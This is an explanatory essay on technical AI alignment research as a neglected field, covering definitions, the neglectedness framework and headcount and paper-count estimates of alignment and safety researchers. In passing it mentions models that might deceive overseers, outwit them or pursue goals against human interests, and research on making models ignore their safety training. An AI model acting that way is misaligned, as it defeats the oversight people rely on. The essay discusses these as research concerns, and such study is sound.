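# Technical alignment research as a neglected field: how many researchers work on it, why so few, and how to add more

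## What alignment research is and what it means to call it neglected

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be certain that the purpose they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase "AI alignment" to only around 2016. People in the field have long called alignment research neglected because, they say, too few researchers work on it and very few of those are professors.

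Suppose a company asks an AI model to reorganise its supply chain, and the model returns a plan of several hundred steps with 40,000 lines of code to carry it out. The managers want to know whether any of it breaks the law. The staff don't have time to read it all, and they can't understand some of what they do read. They could ask the model, but they don't know whether to trust its answer. Better training doesn't easily solve this, because the usual methods have people judge a model's outputs and reward the good ones, and a judge who cannot tell a lawful plan from one that only looks lawful will reward both. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task needs.

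Something like this has already happened at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. So far the problem is mostly the volume of code, which Bodkin and colleagues expect to overwhelm human oversight long before the code itself becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

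Alignment researchers have several proposals for supervising work of this kind. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying work. Recursive reward modelling uses layers of AI evaluators, with human judgement at the top. Process supervision scores each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) adds a scheme for questions that no single expert can answer, in which specialists only rule out wrong answers and a statistical formula uses their exclusions to estimate how often the model is right. The evidence for most of these ideas is thin. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the support for debate as mainly theoretical, and finds that process supervision has been shown to work mostly in mathematics and code, where a grader can check each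 step. A grader could check few of the steps in a plan for a supply chain.

### Alignment, safety and capabilities

AI safety research is the wider category of technical work on preventing harm from AI. It includes alignment, evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), robustness (keeping a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs) and monitoring (watching a model at work). For example, one team might test whether the supply-chain model could break into a rival's computers, and another might use a second model to flag suspicious steps in the plan. Both teams would be doing safety research without changing the model that writes the plans.

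Outsiders often miss the difference between alignment research and other AI safety work. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) wrote *PSA*, a short online post, after one conversation with someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was working out how to align superintelligent AI. They pointed out that much of that community does capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy and other work that bears on alignment only indirectly.

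Some writers dispute that alignment is part of safety. Engineers of aircraft or reactors list what a system should do separately from the harms it must not cause, and a system can do everything it should and still hurt people. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) concludes from this that alignment is not a subset of safety. Other writers use "alignment" more broadly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses "backward alignment" for monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, most of which others would call safety work.

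Jha and colleagues find three meanings of "AI alignment" in the machine-learning literature alone. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks its users set. Others judge it by whether its use worsens undesirable social trends. A third group, which includes many of the people who coined the term, cares whether a future system would pursue goals of its own against human interests. These ideals can conflict. A model trained to invent fewer facts is a more reliable tool and spreads less misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that a more competent model is also better able to outwit its overseers.

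Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. A capabilities paper shows that a system can do something, usually on average, whereas an alignment paper would ideally show that a system will not do something even when someone pushes it to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that when a model gets 99.9% of a test right, the informative part is the 0.1% it got wrong.

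Alignment research can overlap in practice with work that makes AI more capable, and the standard example is training from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody could write down a good measure of success. They showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot moving and asked which clip was better. They used the answers to train a neural network to score clips, so that a bigger gap between two scores meant a higher chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring clip. The robot's controller then learned to raise the predicted score, while new comparisons kept correcting the scoring network. About an hour of human feedback taught the robot to do a backflip. The paper's introduction presents the work as a way both to extend the reach of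 machine learning and to address the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. On requests like those OpenAI's customers sent, the contractors preferred a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original with 175 billion. The alignment method had also made a much better product, and OpenAI went on to use it in ChatGPT. Alignment researchers still disagree over whether this work mainly laid the groundwork for solving harder problems or mainly sped up the industry. Anyone who sorts research by its main aim therefore has to make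 a judgment about such papers that reading them does not settle.

### Where researchers work and how they publish

Universities, frontier labs, nonprofits and government institutes all employ people to do this research. In a university, the basic unit is a small group led by a principal investigator, usually a professor, who raises the group's money and supervises its students. PhD students do much of the research. Their PhDs take three to six years, depending on the country, and they live on a stipend from the principal investigator's grants or from a fellowship. The university normally pays the professor's salary, and grants pay for most of the rest, including computing. This funding usually comes from several sources. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper on human oversight, lists funding for its academic authors from the German Research Foundation, a German federal ministry, and a Dutch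 project financed jointly by the state and the media companies RTL and DPG.

Most professors in the United States work towards tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only for a serious reason or in a financial emergency. A new assistant professor typically has about six years to build a record of papers and grants. Senior colleagues and outside referees then judge that record, and a candidate who is denied tenure has to leave.

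Frontier labs pay salaries and usually shares, and they decide which problems their staff work on. Nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center depend on donations and grants. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute pay their researchers from public budgets. People move between all three. Geoffrey Irving, whom Tom Reed interviewed in June 2026, did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then served as chief scientist of the UK institute, and now has his own nonprofit, Resolution.

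Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, rather than in journals as in many other fields. The three most prestigious are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), each held once a year. Authors submit a full paper by a fixed date. Several reviewers score it, the authors reply, and an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the submission deadline at 6 May and the notification date at 24 September, so authors wait less than five months for a decision. Students who want academic jobs and assistant professors who want tenure need papers accepted at these conferences.

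NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 for its main programme in 2025. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the organisers accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, or 24.5%, with the help of 20,518 reviewers. The field also has journals, but papers reach a larger audience at the conference. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from three journals in its December programme to make them more visible.

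### The arithmetic of neglect

In everyday speech a neglected field is one that deserves more attention. Funders who call alignment neglected usually have something narrower in mind, from a framework that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving first devised for comparing causes. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives a version with numbers in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It asks how much good one more person or dollar would do, and splits the answer into three factors:

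- Importance: how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem.
- Tractability: what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve.
- Neglectedness: how few resources the problem receives already.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes the factors as ratios. With researchers as the resource, they become:

(value ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in researchers) × (% increase in researchers ÷ extra researcher)

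The middle terms cancel and leave the value of one extra researcher. In a field of N people, one more is an increase of 1/N. If a given percentage increase always buys the same amount of progress, whatever the size of the field, then the value of one more researcher is proportional to 1/N. That condition amounts to saying that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers:

progress = k × ln(N)

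gain from one more researcher = k × ln((N + 1)/N) ≈ k/N

In a field of 300 researchers, one more adds about 0.0033k, while in a field of 3,000, one more adds about 0.00033k, a tenth as much. Each doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress, but doubling takes 300 recruits in the small field and 3,000 in the large one. The constant k covers everything else about a field, including its importance and tractability, so the factor of ten applies only between fields with the same k. The formula also ignores differences between researchers.

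In essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the benefit from a field grows roughly with the logarithm of the work put into it. He treats a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with about as many taking one to ten years of work as ten to a hundred, or a hundred to a thousand. He assumes that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. If people solve the easy problems first, each batch yields about the same benefit as the last but takes ten times as much work. Cotton-Barratt tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The logarithmic rule predicts that a unit of work should be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. When the simulated field worked on all its problems at once, the result was closer to a quarter.

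Some historical evidence also supports logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern. But young fields may behave differently. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whom Cotton-Barratt also cites, found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under a square root, one more researcher in a field of 300 is worth about 3.2 times as much as in a field of 3,000, compared with ten times under a logarithm. Alignment is a young field, so ten is probably better read as a round figure towards the high end. The estimate is also loose because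 the usual calculation uses this year's headcount, while Cotton-Barratt's model counts all the work a field has ever received.

Returns might even rise for a while in a very small field, where newcomers lack supervisors and referees. The framework does not suit that case. EA Forum's *ITN framework* explains that Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which allows for constant or increasing returns.

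A small number of researchers is not enough reason to work on a problem. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that if other funders are well informed and have the same goals, the small size of a field is weak evidence of what one more person could do there. *ITN 201* warns against defining a problem broadly to estimate its importance and then narrowly to count the people working on it. For example, crediting alignment with averting every harm from AI, but counting only the researchers who work on superintelligence, inflates the estimated value of adding another researcher.

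### Three claims in one

People who call alignment neglected, and ask for money on that ground, are usually making three claims at once:

1. Few people work on alignment, for a problem of its importance.
2. Incentives explain the shortage: what conferences accept, what departments hire for and what companies pay draw researchers to other subjects.
3. Money or new posts could change this.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be false while the others are true. A field can be small because capable people looked at it and saw no way to make progress. In that case, someone hired into a new professorship would work on an easier problem under the same name. Or incentives may have kept researchers away, but a grant programme may still add nobody, because the people it funds would have done the same work at a lab or a nonprofit.

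## Deciding who counts as an alignment researcher and counting them

People who know the field well give estimates ranging from "almost nobody" to a few thousand for how many people work on alignment. They disagree mostly about whom to include, so anyone testing the claim that few people work on alignment has to decide who counts before looking at any number.

Most of the careful counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their working week on alignment count as one FTE. The unit suits a field in which many people also teach, run organisations or work on other parts of machine learning, but whoever does the counting has to guess how other people divide their time.

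### Which work counts

Writers commonly use one of three rules to decide who counts as an alignment researcher, though few state theirs explicitly. A superintelligence rule includes only work aimed directly at aligning systems far more capable than people. An alignment rule includes any work on aligning AI systems or understanding how well aligned they are, covering both current commercial models and models that nobody has built. A safety rule includes all technical safety work, so it also covers evaluations, robustness and monitoring.

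A theorist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) who looks for methods that would work on AI of any ability counts as an alignment researcher under every definition, but most people are harder to classify.

A professor of interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, might have six students who trace how a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. This is basic science of neural networks, and a strict reader of the alignment rule might leave it out. The next year, the same students might use the same tools to look for internal signs that a model is saying something it represents as false, which is plainly alignment research. Under the superintelligence rule, the group probably doesn't count in either year unless the professor can explain why the method should still work on a much more capable model. The professor also teaches two courses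 and sits on a hiring committee, so may count as only half an FTE, while the six students count as six.

Robustness researchers are also hard to classify. A PhD student who trains a self-driving car's vision system to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it is doing safety research, but few people would call it alignment. If the student then studies why certain odd strings of characters make a chat model give instructions that its developers trained it to refuse, the mathematics hardly changes, but the alignment rule now arguably applies. Robustness is a large and old part of machine learning, so a safety rule that included all of it would give a far bigger number than any of the published headcounts. In practice, those include only the robustness researchers who describe their work as AI safety.

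The last case is an engineer at a frontier lab who trains the next commercial model to follow instructions and admit when it is unsure. This work is alignment in the literal sense of making a model do what its developers intend. The superintelligence rule still excludes it, and a funder might too, because customers want obedient models and the company would pay for the work anyway. But a university looking for people who can supervise alignment students would want to know about this engineer.

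The alignment rule comes closest to the ordinary meaning of alignment research. Most published numbers are based on something closer to the safety rule, because counting a safety organisation's staff is easier than sorting them by their recent work.

### The dispute of June 2026

Nguyen and Barnett published *PSA* on 12 June 2026, claiming in the title that almost nobody is working on alignment. They could name only ARC, some scattered people at universities or working alone, and probably a new organisation called Sequent. They later added parts of Google DeepMind that work on debate and on the theory of agents. Their definition excluded evaluations, policy and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned). They thought research on understanding misalignment should perhaps count in part.

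Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and was the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, objected that this was a significant overstatement. He estimated that "a few hundred people" do what he would call direct alignment work. He included research on supervising models at scale, on how training generalises to new situations, on interpretability, and on provoking bad behaviour to study it. He agreed that far more effort goes into incremental improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of ability, and that most people underrate such methods. He was arguing against a definition that favoured his own organisation, since ARC is the first name on Nguyen and Barnett's list. He gave no breakdown, so the figure is an informed impression from someone with more than a decade in the field.

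Other readers questioned whether Nguyen and Barnett had applied their rule consistently. One pointed out that ARC's theoretical work is an ambitious and speculative kind of interpretability, and asked why researchers who build on current interpretability methods should not also count. Another argued that debate does not scale indefinitely and only produces a training signal, so if debate research counts, much other work on current models should too.

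Another objection was that "superintelligent alignment" can mean two things. Some researchers want techniques that would work for an AI of any ability. Others want techniques good enough for the first superintelligent systems, hoping those systems could then help align their successors. The second goal might be much easier, and someone pursuing it may work only on existing models.

One commenter gave two possible reasons for the narrow rule, without fully endorsing them. Researchers may learn little about superintelligent models from what works on current ones, and researchers who have to get results on current models will drift towards methods that work only because those models are weak. If both are true, most of Christiano's few hundred people are working on a different problem. Christiano expects that researchers can carry lessons from one generation of models to the next, in which case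 those people are working on the right problem. People who disagree about this will keep getting different headcounts from the same list of names.

Nguyen and Barnett soon changed their title to say that almost nobody is *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. In the current version of *PSA*, they call the original title "unnecessarily provocative" and explain that they meant work that "unarguably" tries to align superintelligence. That claim is defensible, but counting only undisputed cases will give a small number in any field whose members disagree about methods. The list was also incomplete. Readers added CORAL, Geodesic Research, Softmax and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader quoted a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, as saying that MIRI still has a very small alignment team.

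### Counts from 2016 to 2023

Ten years ago it mattered less who counted as an alignment researcher, because the field was tiny by any definition. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, MIRI had the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came next with three to four full-time equivalents, most of whom had joined at the end of that year, and OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. Robert Wiblin estimated for 80,000 Hours in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on the problem. He included strategy and policy in the field as well as technical research, and estimated its total 2017 spending at $9 million, up from $3 million in 2015.

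The next widely circulated figure was 300, from 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022). A reader asked how there could still be only 300 people when AI safety had been at the top of the effective altruism movement's agenda for most of a decade. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, replied that the definition was strict. It excluded people still training for a career in AI safety, as well as the time Hilton spent writing about the subject. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, recalls reaching a similar result in 2022, with about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and another 100 in non-technical work.

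A few months later, Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised the 80,000 Hours estimate from 300 to 400 people, about three quarters of them technical, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton warned that the increase came from a better estimate rather than from a notable change in the field. The new estimate took about two days of work, compared with three or four hours for the old one.

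Hilton excluded engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose. He also excluded work on other problems that might indirectly affect the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as preventing wars between great powers. He then estimated the number of technical FTEs in three ways:

| Starting point | Mean estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety | 196 | 76 to 536 |
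| Gavin Leech's method, which also counts relevant academic work | 580 | 125 to 1,848 |
| McAleese's 2022 list of organisations, slightly recategorised | 267 | 110 to 552 |

To combine them, Hilton took the geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

The ordinary average of the three estimates would be 348. A geometric mean gives less weight to an unusually high estimate, which here is Leech's, and Leech tried hardest to include universities. AI Watch and McAleese's list both start from known organisations, so they are likely to miss the same people. If so, two of the three estimates share the same error, and the true number is closer to Leech's figure than the geometric mean suggests.

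Hilton also estimated that about 770 people support this research in other roles, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. That interval is too wide to be useful, but it does show why a count of "people in AI safety" can easily be double or triple a count of researchers.

80,000 Hours has since moved to a broader category. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, it estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI, which include loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons, and the concentration of power. Because this figure covers much more than technical alignment research, the change from 400 to a few thousand is not a growth rate.

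### McAleese's count of 2025

The most detailed headcount so far is the one that McAleese published in September 2025. It deserves a close look because anyone can check its parts. McAleese built it in four steps:

1. He compiled a list of organisations that do technical AI safety research, with the year each one started and, where relevant, the year it closed.
2. For each organisation he looked at its team page, LinkedIn and its published research, and then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its FTEs.
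3. For each year from 2010 to 2025, he added up the FTEs of the organisations that existed in that year.
4. He fitted curves to the yearly totals and found that an exponential fitted best.

The list included 629 FTEs. Of these, 25 belonged to groups marked as closed in 2024 (MIRI's technical team, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a group at New York University), which left 604 FTEs in 67 active organisations. In the fitted curves, the number of organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. A separate list of non-technical organisations, covering policy, governance and advocacy, added about 500 FTEs.

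The total of 604 is not accurate to the last digit. McAleese had listed the nonprofit Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs on one line and 40 on the other. After a reader noticed, McAleese deleted one line, and Apart now has a single entry of 30. This correction changed the total by about 3%.

McAleese's categories make it possible to see how much the choice of rule matters. The active FTEs in the table divide up as follows:

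| Category | Active FTEs |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
| Everything else | 26 |

Under the safety rule, all 604 FTEs count. One way to apply the alignment rule is to remove evaluations, security, control and a few small categories such as forecasting and monitoring, which leaves 461. The miscellaneous category mixes work on supervising models, resisting attacks and other things, and removing it too leaves 271. The count under the alignment rule is therefore about 270 to 460 FTEs, which agrees with the few hundred that Christiano estimated nine months later.

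Only 12 full-time-equivalent researchers work on agent foundations and similar theory, four of them at ARC. Adding Sequent, the relevant parts of Google DeepMind and scattered academics might bring the number of researchers working on aligning superintelligence to a few dozen.

These divisions are rough because McAleese gave each organisation a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are listed under interpretability, although Anthropic also trains models to behave well and tests whether they do. But no reasonable reclassification would close the gap between 12 and 604. Under the 1/N rule, one more researcher looks about 50 times as valuable if the count is 12 rather than 604, so using 12 only makes sense if the problem is defined just as narrowly.

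### How fast the headcount has grown

McAleese's growth rate is less reliable than his total. In the third step, he assumed that every organisation had been its 2025 size since it started. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010, when the company was new. His table adds up to 108 FTEs for 2016, including 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, whereas *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* had put DeepMind at three to four and OpenAI at no more than 1.5. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

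Early totals that are too high make later growth look too slow. Going from 108 FTEs in 2016 to 604 in 2025 takes growth of 21% a year:

(604 ÷ 108)^(1/9) ≈ 1.21

McAleese's 2022 analysis estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. Starting from 50, the same calculation gives growth of 32% a year. The field has probably grown faster than 21% a year, but how much faster depends on the starting figure, which nobody recorded carefully.

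The table contains some evidence of growth that doesn't depend on assumptions about the past. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 active FTEs, or 40%. The largest are the UK AI Security Institute with 50, the evaluation nonprofit METR with 31, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29. Some of these people moved from older groups (METR began as a project inside ARC), so not all 243 are additions to the field.

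The model McAleese fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below what he calls the "true value" of 604. But 604 is also an estimate. It comes from a longer list of organisations, and some of those added were already active in 2022. The 2022 count also had a large category for people outside the listed organisations. McAleese had found about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees by going through six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work. The 2025 table has no such category, though it lists a couple of individuals separately. Because the two totals leave out different people, the apparent doubling from 300 to 600 in three years is only roughly right.

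Another reader noted that the figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in McAleese's older analysis to over 100 in the newer one. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, he must be missing people now as well. By this reader's estimate, the true total for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's count, or between about 900 and 1,200.

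The reasoning is sensible, but most of the revision comes from a changed assumption about how organisations grew. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one FTE and grew linearly to its current size. Applying that assumption to the 2025 table gives about 34 FTEs for 2016 instead of 108. The newly listed organisations therefore explain almost none of the jump for that year, so the jump is poor evidence that the present total is too low. The entries for labs and universities provide better evidence of an undercount.

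### Staff at the frontier labs

McAleese's table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90, or 15% of the field. Readers found this surprisingly low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese said he had worked from the labs' research agendas and publications, and had tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that large numbers of staff who sometimes work on safety could add considerably to the real total.

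Estimating the number of alignment researchers from publications is especially difficult for labs, because much of the alignment work on a commercial model never appears in a paper. An engineer who trains a model to admit uncertainty may publish nothing for years. Outside observers cannot tell from the model and its launch documents whether five people or fifty did the work.

Six months later, the newspaper columnist Olson (2026) gave a much higher figure in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Using a "rough estimate" of the companies' staffing, she wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so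 about 3.4% worked on safety. OpenAI had roughly 200 of the 373 and xAI had two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

McAleese counted 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and did not list xAI. The two tallies differ most on OpenAI, where Olson's is about 13 times as large. Hiring between September and March cannot explain much of that gap, so the two were probably counting different jobs. As Mentat points out, the column leaves "safety" undefined, and a safety role at an AI company can mean alignment research, attacking models to find weaknesses, policy, or stopping customers from misusing the product. McAleese tried to count only research teams. His OpenAI figure is probably too low under the safety rule, and Olson's is probably too high under the alignment rule.

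Both numbers can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said it had about 20 people that year. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the safety of very advanced AI had left the company. Departures on that scale can change a lab's place in the table within months. They matter less for the field as a whole, since people who leave a lab often continue the same research elsewhere.

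Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the 2025 total from 604 to 892. The two figures have different dates and definitions, so this substitution only tests how sensitive the total is. It shows that one judgment about whom to include at four companies can increase the estimated size of the field by almost half.

### Researchers at universities

University groups make up about a fifth of McAleese's count. His table does not mark which entries belong to universities, but sixteen active ones clearly do:

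| University | Groups in McAleese's table (FTEs) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| California, Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI (10), Jacob Steinhardt (9), Dawn Song (5) | 24 |
| Stanford | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) | 20 |
| Cambridge | David Krueger (15) | 15 |
| MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (10), Max Tegmark (5) | 15 |
| Northeastern | David Bau (12) | 12 |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Sharon Li (10) | 10 |
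| Peking | Yaodong Yang (10) | 10 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer (8) | 8 |
| Harvard | AI Safety Student Team (5) | 5 |
| New York | He He (4) | 4 |
| Massachusetts Amherst | Scott Niekum (4) | 4 |
| George Washington | Shi Feng (3) | 3 |
| Louisville | Roman Yampolskiy (1) | 1 |
| All | 16 groups | 131 |

The 131 FTEs are 21.7% of 604. Thirteen of the sixteen entries are each the group of one named professor, and together they have 96 FTEs, or about seven per group. Most of these people must be students and postdoctoral researchers. So a professor who builds an alignment group adds several people to the headcount, although some of the students might have entered the field anyway.

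Not all 131 would count under the alignment rule. The Stanford centre is the largest entry, and much of its work is on proving that software in safety-critical systems such as aircraft behaves correctly. Several of the other groups also do a good deal of their work on robustness and security.

The list also undercounts researchers. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. The same researcher noted that many Chinese groups were missing, and the only group listed from a Chinese university is Yang's at Peking University. The list also omits Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon and Florian Tramèr's at ETH Zurich. Both are well known for finding ways to make language models ignore their safety training, so they belong on the list if the rule for what counts as safety research is applied consistently.

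These gaps arise because McAleese was looking for organisations. A nonprofit with "AI safety" in its name is easy to find, but a professor who has two students on alignment and five on something else has no reason to set up a separate organisation or advertise the group as a safety group. McAleese has said that his count would also miss a researcher who divides the week between testing models on standard benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. In 2024, he told Vaipan on the EA Forum that he suspected safety research in universities had grown faster than the number of people in new effective altruist organisations, and that the real total could be much higher than his model's estimate.

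People disagree about how much these academics add. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues for a generous view, but some of its readers replied that most academics who supervise safety research have little useful to say about aligning very advanced AI. The June 2026 dispute was over the same question about lab staff.

A better count would start from a list of named researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, keeps a public directory of academics interested in existential safety. Someone could write to each of them, and to professors who publish on robustness and interpretability, and ask how many people in their group spent at least half of the past year on alignment. Academics can join the directory without doing much alignment work, so the replies would matter more than the length of the list. The survey would take a few weeks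 and would replace the weakest numbers in every headcount since 2017.

The best available figure for all technical safety research is probably around 1,000 full-time equivalents. Using Olson's figures for the labs brings McAleese's total to 892, and doubling his academic entries to allow for missing groups brings it to 1,023. The doubling is a guess based on the one academic group whose entry was checked by a member, which had nearly twice as many people as McAleese had listed. For alignment research alone, "a few hundred" still seems right. Even the higher total would miss professors who spend a day or two a week on alignment, because their names appear on papers but rarely on safety organisations' staff pages.

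## Measuring safety's share of published machine-learning research

Headcounts miss some professors whose work can still be counted through their published papers. Several groups have used paper counts to estimate AI safety's share of the research. Their estimates range from about 2% to more than 8%, depending on which papers they counted, from which years, and how they defined safety.

### How a paper count works

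Anyone who wants to know safety's share has to take five steps:

1. Choose a corpus, meaning the collection of papers to search.
2. Write a definition of safety research that settles the borderline cases.
3. Classify every paper in the corpus.
4. Check a sample of the results against human judgement.
5. Divide the number of safety papers by the number of papers in the corpus.

The third step has changed most. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases by keyword and adjusted the searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic. In their results, *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical safety papers of any journal, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common techniques. Few people who work on aligning language models would recognise this as their field. Keywords are also ambiguous, since "alignment"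 can mean lining up two medical images. Newer counts usually use a language model to read each title and abstract, because it can apply a long definition and consider context.

A definition of safety research can also depend on motive. The compilers of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covers work on the safety of "transformative" AI, had trouble deciding whether to include robustness papers by Dan Hendrycks. One compiler thought they probably didn't belong, because someone would have written them even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. Whether a paper would have been written anyway is close to what a funder wants to know, but it is rarely clear from the title and abstract.

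For the fourth step, researchers usually report precision, the share of papers labelled as safety that really are about safety, and recall, the share of all safety papers that the classifier found. Low precision makes the count too high, and low recall makes it too low.

### About 2% of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has searched the largest corpus, which combines five sources and covers more than 280 million scholarly articles on every subject. From these, ETO selects the AI articles that have an English title or abstract. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 of the selected articles from 2018 to 2023 were about AI safety, or about 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, an average of 33% a year. An earlier edition, *The state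 of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022.

ETO uses a deliberately broad definition that counts research on making AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias as well as alignment. It would include a paper on stopping a credit-scoring model from discriminating by race, but exclude research agendas, polls of researchers and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

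To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. Other researchers at the centre independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. Staff then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them looking for particular words, and trained a statistical model on the labels that the rules produced. ETO's *Documentation* reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel:

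45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 41,000

Precision and recall probably differ between the test and the whole corpus, but this correction assumes they are the same. ETO's published scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety, compared with 2% or 3% across AI research. When a subject is this rare, even a low rate of false positives can distort the count. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 1.8 million AI articles in ETO's latest edition, it would add 18,000 false safety articles. Some of the 83 rules also used the year of publication, so the classifier itself may have produced part of the 312% growth.

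ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period forward to 2019–2024. The new country table lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's table for all AI research implies about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is now about 3%.

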